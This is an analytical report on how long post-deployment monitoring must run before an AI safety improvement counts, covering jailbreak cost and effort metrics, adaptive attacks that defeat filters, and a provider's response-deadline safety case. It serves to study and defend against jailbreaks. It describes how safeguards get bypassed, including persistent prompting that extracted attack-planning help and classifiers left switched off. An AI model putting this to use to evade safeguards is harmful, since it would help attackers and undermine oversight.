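# How long post-deployment monitoring must run before an AI safety gain counts

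## What a safety gain is and how it can fade

Companies that offer AI systems to the public keep changing them after release. They retrain the model, add filters, ban accounts and rewrite the model's standing instructions. Some of these changes are meant to improve safety, for example by reducing how often the model gives dangerous instructions or responds badly to people in distress. Finding out whether such a change has worked requires measuring the system in use, which is called post-deployment monitoring. The field is young. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, conducted for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its list of open questions includes how often to monitor a model and when to stop re-evaluating it.

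OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that on 3 October 2025 the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that responses that fell short of the company's standard had become 65% to 80% less common than with the 15 August version. The company had at most 24 days of real use to go on, so it could not yet know whether the improvement would last or mostly fade by spring, and it would have to keep monitoring to find out. This report asks how long that monitoring should run before the improvement counts.

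A *safety gain* is the fall in a stated harm or failure rate that a change causes, compared with what would have happened without the change. The comparison matters because the rate might have fallen anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also defines "marginal risk" counterfactually, as the risk that a model's release adds to what already exists. The *monitoring window* is the period, or the amount of use, over which somebody observes the gain before claiming it. This window can be zero. For example, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, based on internal tests rather than observed use. *Fade* is the shrinking of a gain over time after the change.

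The *provider* develops a model and offers access to it, while an *operator* is a business or institution that runs the model in its own product or work. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, give the example of Duolingo Max, an application built on OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI is the provider in this case and Duolingo is the operator. OpenAI fills both roles for ChatGPT.

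A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse, banning accounts, or running a classifier (a second model that screens requests and answers). A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a *patch* is a change to the safeguards that blocks a known jailbreak or failure. A *universal jailbreak* works across a whole class of harmful requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the method must turn any question into one that the model answers as it would with no restrictions. Companies use the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks in public statements. Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic had described the jailbreak behind a US government response as "a potential narrow, non-universal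 jailbreak", and that the company still maintained nobody had found a universal one against its model Claude Mythos. "Patched" can describe gains of very different size, because a patch for a universal jailbreak blocks a method that works across a whole class of harmful requests and a patch for a narrow one does not.

### What an announcement of improvement can mean

A company that announces a safety improvement may mean that a particular failure no longer happens, that failures of that kind have become rarer, or that fewer people are harmed. Each claim needs its own measurement because one can be true without the others.

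To show that a failure is fixed, testers replay it many times on the new version, because a model can answer the same input differently on different runs. However, *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers changed only the date stated in the model's instructions, and up to 32% of the jailbreaks they had previously reproduced then failed. So a tester who replays last month's jailbreak under today's date and sees it fail may be seeing the effect of the date rather than a fix.

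Showing that a failure is rare requires a rate, such as failures per thousand relevant conversations or per hundred attack attempts, including kinds of attack nobody has tried before. Replaying old failures cannot provide that rate. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports an automated search for attacks, run afresh on each of four generations of Google's Gemma models. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another, so a replay test would have suggested that each new generation had fixed nearly everything. But the fresh search succeeded 33.7% of the time against Gemma 3, compared with 19.0% against its predecessor, Gemma 2. There were only three runs per model, so the direction of this difference is more trustworthy than its size.

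*JailMeter* (2026) seems to point the other way. It tested 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell as the models got newer. The two results are compatible because *JailMeter* used a fixed list of methods, while the other result came from a search that adapted to each model. A newer model may well resist the old list better without being harder to break for someone who searches for new attacks. The denominator also depends on which requests are counted. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates plain harmful requests from adversarially rewritten versions of them, and a change can help with the plain requests without helping with the rewritten ones.

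Model outputs are only indirect evidence of whether people are harmed less. OpenAI's 65% to 80% figure counts responses that missed a written standard; measuring harm would require finding out what happened to the users afterwards. Stein and colleagues separate usage information (logs, user feedback) from impact and incident information (incident reports, surveys of affected groups), much of which lies outside the provider's own records. Severity also matters, since failures can become rarer while the remaining ones get worse. Rao and colleagues relay the worry that some harm may be spread over thousands of people and be unobservable in any one of them.

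### Who makes a gain fade

A safety gain can fade because of what attackers, users and operators do. Attackers find new ways past the safeguard and share them, so a patch against last month's jailbreak stops a shrinking proportion of current attacks. Users learn which wording gets an answer, or they trust the system with riskier matters because it seems safer. Operators change the system, for example by training the model further on their own data or loosening a filter that annoys customers.

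The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, writes in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing (2025) that safeguards "require continuous development". Clymer and colleagues also expect a safeguard's effectiveness to change after release as the pool of adversaries grows.

A failure found months after a change does not prove that the gain faded, because the failure may have been there all along. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a covert GAO exercise in which investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and with damaging infrastructure. All four refused at first, but the investigators persisted and, in under 12 hours per chatbot, obtained information that GAO judged viable for planning an attack. A test that stopped at the refusals would have recorded four working safeguards, and a later, longer test would have seemed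 to show a decline. More likely, the weakness was there from the start and the short test missed it.

The failure may also be under way without anyone knowing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company ran those exchanges over eleven months while its classifiers against bioweapons requests were off. The company later downgraded its own February verdict. On a chart of *known* failures, such a discovery appears as a sudden jump, although the protection had been missing for months. A longer monitoring window can reveal fade, but repeating a weak test doesn't make it stronger, and waiting a year does little if the provider isn't looking in the right place.

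Sometimes the system changes before anyone can tell whether a safety gain has lasted. On 12 November 2025, forty days after the ChatGPT update, OpenAI published results for its next model in the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The new default-style chat model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version on the tests for mental health and emotional reliance, but still better than the August one. In early live comparisons it looked slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. Here the gain differed somewhat because the model was new, not because attackers or users had worn a safeguard down. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, treats whether a changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim as a separate question,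 and warns that a successful update is no evidence that the system is still safe.

### Calendar time, exposure and attacker effort

The length of a monitoring window is measured in one of three units. Calendar time is the easiest to state and suits slow processes, such as gradual changes in users' habits, but a quiet month counts the same as a busy one.

*Exposure* is the amount of relevant use observed, in conversations, tasks or attack attempts. Relevant use can be a small share of all use. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 10,000, showed possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency. If an operator's users resembled ChatGPT's and sent 10,000 messages a month, the operator would see roughly one relevant message a month. That is twelve in a year, and rare events need far more observations than that. A provider with hundreds of millions of users would see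 twelve almost at once, so the two could report the same twelve-month window with very different exposure.

Attacker effort is the time that capable people spend trying to defeat the safeguard. Providers can build it up before release through red-teaming, in which recruited testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports over 1,700 hours of red-teaming against one such defence, during which no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. Clymer and colleagues propose plotting the hours a tester spends on evasion against the number of harmful requests fulfilled. Much of this effort can come before release, and half a year of deployment may add none if nobody serious is trying. A count of hours means little without the definition of success used. The figures "under 12 hours" and "over 1,700 hours"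 can't be compared directly, because GAO's investigators needed useful information for an attack scenario, which is a different task from getting eight full answers by one method.

### A gain that halves every two months

Suppose a change cuts a harm by 80% on the day it goes live, and the gain then halves every two months. It stands at 40% after two months, 20% after four, and just over 1% after twelve. The average gain over a window is

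G0 × h/(T ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

where G0 is the gain at the start (80%), h is the time in which the gain halves (two months), T is the length of the window in the same unit, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The formula comes from adding up the gain at every moment, G0 × 2^(−t/h), from the start to time T, and dividing by T. For one month it gives about 68%. For twelve months it gives about 19%.

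Both numbers are correct, so a company could truthfully report 68% after one month, but a reader who took that as a forecast for the year would overestimate the benefit by a factor of more than three. However long the system runs, the change prevents only about 2.3 months' worth of the original harm, and half of that benefit comes in the first two months. The calculation assumes that harm would have continued at a steady rate without the change. If that rate doubled smoothly over the year because more people used the system, the twelve-month figure would drop to about 15.5%, because more of the harm would fall in the later months, when the change prevents less of it.

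The gain might instead fall to a stable floor of 40%, with only the part above the floor halving every two months. That could happen if a patch permanently stopped careless misuse but determined attackers found ways around it. The average is then 40% plus the same formula, with the initial 40 points above the floor in place of G0.

| Months since the change | Fades to nothing: average so far | Fades to nothing: gain on that day | Falls to a floor: average so far | Falls to a floor: gain on that day |
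|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 57% | 74% | 68% |
| 3 | 50% | 28% | 65% | 54% |
| 6 | 34% | 10% | 57% | 45% |
| 12 | 19% | 1% | 49% | 41% |

After one month the two averages differ by six percentage points, a gap that noisy data can easily hide. After a year one change is still preventing two-fifths of the harm and the other is preventing almost none. The two-month half-life is an assumption made to simplify the arithmetic, but the same difficulty arises without it, because early data reveal little about how much of a gain will last even when they measure its initial size well.

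### How long to watch

One answer is to count the gain at release if skilled attackers have already spent enough hours testing the safeguard. Another is to count it provisionally, as long as the provider meets a *response deadline*, the longest time it allows itself between noticing a failed safeguard and restoring safety or restricting access. Clymer and colleagues use one month, which they call an arbitrary stand-in. The most cautious answer is to monitor for a long time before counting anything, because adaptation can be slow and an attacker may wait. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a finite certification period leaves open the risk of a waiting attacker if that attacker can make the system look exactly as it would without an attack, can see when the certificate becomes irrevocable, and still has access afterwards.

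The disagreement is about how fast attackers, users and operators adapt, and whether comparing rates before and after a change, or releasing it to some groups later than others, can separate the gain from other influences. It is also about how much use monitors must observe, and what happens to the claim if the provider replaces the system before the monitoring period ends.

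## The case for counting a gain at release, after hard testing

A month of deployment provides evidence about jailbreaks only if people attack the system during that month. A provider can instead hire capable people to attack a safeguard before release. If they fail after enough hours, the provider has already learned what months of ordinary use would have shown, without exposing anyone to the risk. On this view, the gain counts on the day of release.

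Written out, the argument is:

1. The testers are at least as able as the people who will attack the system after release.
2. They have at least as much time as those attackers and know at least as much about the defence.
3. Their methods cover the ones that will appear during the period for which the provider claims the gain.
4. So the testers' failure is as good a guide to that period as the attackers' own failure would be.

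The argument covers only deliberate attacks, because a red team can't reproduce gradual changes in users' habits or an operator's decision to loosen a filter. The safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable, since a provider could claim that breaking the system now takes far more effort than before, as long as someone can measure that effort.

### Measuring effort in hours

The natural tool is survival analysis, which medical researchers use to plot the share of patients still alive over time. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies it to jailbreaks by trying attack strategies one after another and recording how many it takes to succeed. Sur(s) is the probability that none of the first s strategies has succeeded, and Dis(s) = 1 − Sur(s) is the probability that at least one has. Two models can end a test with the same share of successful attacks even if one was jailbroken early and the other late,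 and these curves show the difference. *Risk Under Pressure* objects on similar grounds to success rates measured at a fixed number of queries. Attacks can differ by orders of magnitude in the computation they use, so it proposes counting the computation an attacker uses.

The best-known measurement is how long an expert takes to break a model's safeguards. It comes from the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older system and over 7 hours on the newer one, roughly forty times as long. AISI used expert attackers and the same type of harm both times, and required each jailbreak to achieve a high rate of compliance with forbidden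 requests. The two finished attacks performed about equally well. AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, including these two.

The ratio compares two different tasks. It took ten minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public, and seven hours to invent a new one. If the older system's provider had patched the public attack, the first figure might have been much higher, though nobody knows by how much. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations", but a comparison of two systems can't support a claim that broad.

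The attackers were also improving. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads AISI's red team, calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If the team had improved by the time it tested the newer system, the seven-hour figure understates how much stronger the safeguards had become. But the same trend will make that system easier to break later, even if its safeguards stay the same.

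### Pricing a jailbreak in dollars

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the effort in money. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

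Each combination then went through three rounds, scored separately for each model and each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber). It had to succeed on at least half of 8 harmful requests, then on half of 24 others, and finally on three-quarters of the domain's full set of 72. The team called any combination that passed all three rounds a universal jailbreak. The price is the average cost of finding one by random search. When the search found none for a model, the team calculated a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one, if one exists.

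| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The lowest price for a single domain was $24, for cyber on Grok 4.5. Because the team ran the same attacks on all four models, in two rounds two weeks apart, the ranking is more trustworthy than AISI's ratio. The absolute prices are much less reliable, since they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and guesses at random. On Grok 4.5, the expert's choices succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 6.3% for random ones, so a knowledgeable attacker would pay much less than $58. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successful responses that human reviewers identified,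 so the counts are somewhat too low.

The bottom two rows appeal most to a provider that wants to count a gain at release. FAR.AI is more careful, describing the leaderboard in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

### Skill, knowledge and time

Testers often know more than attackers do. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Anthropic's safeguards, the company gave them direct access to the classifiers' scores, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. These testers could see how close a blocked request came to passing, which an outsider would have to guess.

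*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much such knowledge helps an attacker. Its automated search beat one defence 76% of the time with no information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design. A safeguard that survives informed testers has therefore passed a harder test than most outsiders could set. AISI also expects a novice would need far longer than its expert's seven hours.

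How much a test shows depends on the testers' skill. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a paid bounty programme whose participants made 569,000 attempts to break an intermediate version of the company's defence. They found five serious flaws, but no single attack that answered all the target questions in full detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools, so a company relying on the bounty alone would have claimed too much.

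The final version did better, with one serious flaw (found after 30 hours of work) and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate per hour of effort, even that much testing can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a rate of one per 580 hours (1,736 divided by 3). Fifty people working eight hours a day would put in 580 hours in a day and a half. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. A popular model could attract more hours of attack in its first month than any provider has paid for before release.

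### Why a crowd finds what a team missed

Some hours of testing also add more than others. A small team tends to run through its own ideas and then try variations on them, so its thousandth hour adds less than its tenth. A new person brings a different language, profession or sense of what might work.

Suppose a safeguard has one weakness, and each person independently has a 1% chance of thinking of the approach that exposes it. The chance that at least one of n people finds the weakness is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10% for a team of ten and over 99% for a crowd of 500. Real people share ideas and read the same forums, so the crowd's actual advantage is smaller.

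Nasr and colleagues ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time despite having only limited information about the systems. But experts broke Anthropic's intermediate system after a large bounty had failed to, which shows that having many testers doesn't replace having skilled ones. A provider that wants to count a gain at release needs testing by both a large crowd and skilled experts, and even then release will bring in a bigger crowd.

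### Methods the test did not include

The premise about coverage is the weakest of the three. Many tests replay a fixed list of known attacks, but real attackers use *adaptive attacks*, which they design or revise to beat the particular defence.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Earlier reports had put attackers' success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that an AI system reads), attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time in a standard fixed test and more than 95% of the time with adaptive search. One filter was more resistant, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time.

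These results are strong evidence against fixed tests, but much weaker evidence against measuring the effort needed to break a defence. The researchers gave themselves ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. They also attacked most defences in isolation, whereas large providers use several together.

The same pattern held a year later. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety filter, on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Against a fixed collection of adversarial prompts, the filter cut attackers' success from 25.6% to 8.2%. The team then ran two automated attacks that rewrite their prompts after each refusal, using requests from the same benchmark:

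| Adaptive attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | Defence that keeps updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 17.8% |
| X-Teaming | 50% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 7.8% |

A filter that removed two-thirds of successful attacks on the fixed prompts removed almost none against AutoDAN-Turbo. SafeHarbor, which looks up stored safety rules, did only slightly better. The last column is the researchers' own system, which writes a new rule after each attack it judges to have succeeded. Its advantage was smaller on two other models that were already harder to attack. It also complicates the case for counting a gain at release, because much of its protection comes from rules it writes after release.

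Testing with a fixed list of attacks can even make a system look safer under attack than when it isn't attacked. Three of the eight models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests without the jailbreak. The paper suggests, among other explanations, that these models may recognise what a jailbreak looks like and refuse for that reason. Such a model might do worse against an attack that looks unfamiliar.

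Providers know about this problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in an internal set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra's system card, OpenAI adds that it replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest tools. The new rounds are better evidence for a claim at release because they let the attacker respond to the changes.

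FAR.AI's leaderboard falls between a fixed list and a fresh search because it tests new combinations of known techniques. The team left out any method that learns from the target's responses, since running such methods at scale would cost too much. One of the excluded methods, which AISI announced in February 2026, automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A provider that finished testing in January would have had no result for that method, however many hours of testing it had paid for.

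Tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of method matters. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 29 June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. Yet Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts had already found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) probably refers to the same jailbreak when it reports that AISI's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. OpenAI may have repaired the flaw before FAR.AI's test, so the two results need not conflict. But at an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,200, so inventing a new jailbreak may be cheap even when searching through known methods is expensive.

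### One safeguard, several prices

The effort needed to find a jailbreak also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies describes a model on which his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. AISI gives two reasons. First, companies build some monitoring models for a single category and leave the others with less protection. Second, categories with few legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary customers, whereas requests for help with hacking often resemble honest security work.

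An upgrade can therefore make a model safer in one domain and leave the others unchanged or worse. In FAR.AI's test, the expert-chosen combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. It would have been fair to describe the new release as harder to jailbreak for biological misuse by known methods, but not as safer against jailbreaks in general. So even a successful test supports counting the gain only for the kind of harm it covered.

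The argument hardly applies to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. AISI notes that users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any added monitoring, so the effort needed to persuade the model to comply matters little.

### What the defenders can reply

Defenders of early counting can accept most of this and still ask what waiting would add. Six months without a reported failure might include thousands of hours of skilled attack or almost none, and the provider usually can't tell which. If nobody made a serious attempt, those months are weaker evidence than a single week of paid testing. Some attempts may also have succeeded without being reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies, and criminals have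 no wish to (some may hold back a working method on purpose). With hired testers, the provider at least knows how many hours they worked, what they tried and how far they got.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats elapsed time as evidence in itself. It also partly answers the concern about coverage, because a safeguard that showed no failures throughout 2025 would have been just as untested against AISI's February technique as one that passed a hard test in January. But a monitoring window running through 2026 would have included the technique's arrival. Testing at release covers the methods of that time, and a claim about the following year needs some further reason to think that new ones won't matter. So far there is little reason to think so. AISI keeps finding new ways in, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that outside researchers bypassed some of the model's safeguards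 within days of its launch, though nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June.

A forty-fold rise in the time a jailbreak takes doesn't mean forty times fewer successful attacks. Some attackers will give up, but others will turn to a weaker model, in which case the provider's own figures will improve more than overall safety does. Later attackers can also reuse a published jailbreak. The older system in AISI's comparison took only ten minutes to jailbreak because somebody had already published a method. If the seven-hour jailbreak of the newer system became public too, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the provider noticed and blocked it.

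## The case for counting a gain provisionally, with a deadline for repair

New jailbreaks will keep appearing after release, however hard a provider tests beforehand. But a jailbreak does little damage if the provider blocks it before anyone has time to use it. If causing serious harm with a chatbot's help takes months, a provider that repairs its safeguards within days can count a gain from the day of release. The gain is provisional because it counts only while the provider keeps testing and repairs failures on time.

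Clymer and colleagues, a team of six that includes three people from AISI, give the fullest version of this argument. They wrote it as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, a hypothetical developer tries to show that the expected harm from its AI assistant, with safeguards, is below a chosen threshold. The developer is concerned about people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

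### Measuring the delay

The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests covering the steps where an attacker would need help. Red-teamers then try to get answers. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards) and plots requests fulfilled against evasion time for each tester. This *evasion-cost curve* is more informative than the time to a first jailbreak because it also shows whether the next hundred answers take as much effort as the first. If a tester finds a universal jailbreak after seven hours, the curve stays flat for seven hours and then climbs steeply.

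The test handles account bans and patching differently from real deployment. Actual bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time it takes to get a new account, which a second team measures. Without patching, a tester with a working jailbreak could get through the whole list in one sitting, while a real attacker might get only a few useful answers before the next daily update blocked the method. The developer therefore patches during the test after every three successes or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

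Clymer and colleagues also want testers to earn more when they succeed and to hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder would profit from a clean result. The testers keep testing after release, and they may search the internet for new jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as attackers would.

### From delay to expected harm

A delay prevents harm only if some people give up because of it. The paper's *uplift model* estimates how many do. It compares a world with no assistant ("none"), one with an assistant that has no safeguards ("pre", for pre-mitigation) and one with the safeguarded assistant ("post"). In each case the expected harm per year is

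R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral adds up the chance of success over attempts of every length, giving more weight to the commoner lengths. Only p(t) differs between the three cases.

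The evasion-cost curves enter through a second equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is a number of requests, Q is how many requests a person makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the number of extra days needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Someone facing safeguards reaches the same chance of success as someone without them, but E(r) days later. E(r) varies from person to person, so the full calculation averages over its possible values.

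The assistant's uplift is the harm it adds to a world without it:

U = R(post) − R(none)

There is a slip in the paper's printed formula for R(none), which uses p_pre where the definitions call for p_none. The correct version is

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The printed version subtracts the harm from an unguarded assistant, so it gives the safety gain from the safeguards, R(pre) − R(post), with a minus sign in front. The uplift could then never be positive, and any safeguard that slowed attackers down would make it look as if releasing the assistant prevented harm.

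The model rests on six assumptions:

1. Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they start evenly through the year.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. People facing safeguards make the same requests in the same order as they would otherwise, and just take longer.
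6. People want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose its inputs so that the errors overstate the risk. Choosing such inputs is harder for the second and third assumptions, which are most likely to fail just after a jailbreak becomes public. The publicity may draw in people who would not otherwise have tried, and they may share the answers they get. A developer would have to guess how many more attempts to allow for.

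### Why a month might be short enough

The imaginary developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the assistant is available. If it predicts from the tests that risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Some jailbreaks have no quick fix, but a provider can always switch off a model it hosts.

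Whether that arbitrary month is short enough depends on how quickly risk rises after the safeguards fail, which Clymer and colleagues estimate by simulation. They start attempts at random times and then introduce a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. Risk climbs and eventually levels off at a higher rate. In their example, it crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears.

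A one-month deadline then leaves two months to notice the problem. More generally, the detection lag (the time before the provider notices) and the response deadline must add up to less than the time risk takes to reach the threshold.

The three-month figure depends on illustrative inputs, and the paper calls the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts. A provider would need its own estimate to justify a deadline of a month or any other length.

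When the jailbreak appears, some people in the simulation are already partway through an attempt. The simulation calculates how long they would have needed to get equally far without safeguards, then continues their attempts from that point at the faster pace. The printed pseudocode, however, counts their earlier progress twice. If the simulation itself did the same, it overstated the risk, and the true delay would be longer than three months.

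### A jailbreak that removes sixty days

An example shows what the model implies for the deadline. Suppose an attempt requires answers to 200 requests and a person can use ten answers a day. Without safeguards, the work would take 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, spread evenly over the requests, the attempt would take 80 days at 2.5 answers a day. Then a universal jailbreak appears and removes the 60 days for everybody.

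Someone who starts that day finishes in 20 days, so a provider that took a month to respond would be too late. Someone already on day 40 has 100 answers, which would have taken ten days without safeguards, and needs only ten more days. A person s days into the attempt has (80 − s)/4 days left. Someone on day 76 needs just one more day, so no realistic deadline would stop them. But the jailbreak has saved them only three days, and most people who have worked for 76 days would have finished anyway.

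The safeguards stop people who would give up before finishing. A repair may come too late to stop them even if they haven't finished yet, because they keep the answers they already have. Each day with the jailbreak gives them ten answers, which would otherwise take four days, so it saves them three days. Someone willing to spend X days, where X is between 20 and 80, can finish if they have the jailbreak for at least (80 − X)/3 days. A person who would give up after 50 days needs it for ten days.

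Now suppose 100 people a year start such attempts, evenly spread. Fifty of them give up before day 20, 40 give up on day 50, and ten carry on until they finish. Without safeguards 50 attempts would reach the end, and with safeguards ten do, a gain of 80%. One universal jailbreak in the middle of the year would change the result like this:

| Days the jailbreak stays open | Extra attempts completed | Gain over the year |
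|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 71% |
| 30 | 6.6 | 67% |
| 90 | 13.2 | 54% |

Ten open days are enough for everyone in the middle group who started in the previous 40 days. After that, each further day adds another day's worth of starters, so the number of extra attempts is 40 × (W + 30)/365, where W is the number of days the jailbreak stays open. The number jumps at ten days only because everyone in the middle group has the same patience. If patience varied, the losses would begin earlier and grow gradually.

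With these numbers, a one-month deadline is too long. A week is short enough, but only if it includes the time the provider takes to notice the jailbreak. A provider that needs five days to discover it has fewer than five left to repair it. This also depends on evasion time being spread evenly. If people instead spent all 60 days looking for one way in and then used it freely, someone on day 40 would still have no answers when the public jailbreak appeared, and would need 20 days rather than ten.

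### A provider's version

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) made a similar argument for a real system. AI Safety Level 3 was the company's name for a stricter set of protections, aimed here at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic assumed that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It argued that highly effective universal jailbreaks would rarely be public for long, but declined to put a number on the risk.

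The company said it could often fix a vulnerability in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, while more fundamental flaws might take weeks to months. To test the quicker repair, it took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise and split them by date. It generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days.

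That is good evidence that a provider can quickly repair a familiar kind of failure, but weaker evidence about new kinds, because both halves came from the same exercise. The repair also raised the share of one set of advanced biology questions that the classifier wrongly flagged, from 17.9% to 21.5%. A provider under pressure to meet a deadline can always block more, which inconveniences its ordinary users.

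Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. In the 200-request example, having a jailbreak available on one day in ten would shorten the average attempt from 80 days to about 62. At one day in five, the average would fall to 50 days, just short enough for the middle group to finish. This would be true even if the provider repaired every jailbreak within a day, because a response deadline limits how long each failure lasts but not how many failures there are.

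The comparison is rough, because the example's numbers are invented and Anthropic expected most jailbreaks to make the answers worse, which would reduce the time saved. Clymer and colleagues' developer would also have some protection against frequent failures, because its testers could use the same public jailbreaks, which would raise the estimated risk. A provider that tracked only its repair times would miss the frequent failures.

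### When the harm is faster than the repair

This argument works only if harm is slow. If a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month deadline is useless, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open question. Many ordinary failures cause harm even faster. One bad reply to a suicidal user can harm them that same evening, so a provider that wants to claim a gain in such conversations has to show that bad replies have become rarer, not just promise to fix them quickly.

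Anthropic acknowledges that a person might get a plan from the model in a short time and then carry it out over a longer period without further help. The sixth assumption rules this out by supposing that people gain little from extra answers on any given day. If someone in the example could ask all 200 questions on the first day and save the answers, the provider would have hours to respond instead of 20 days.

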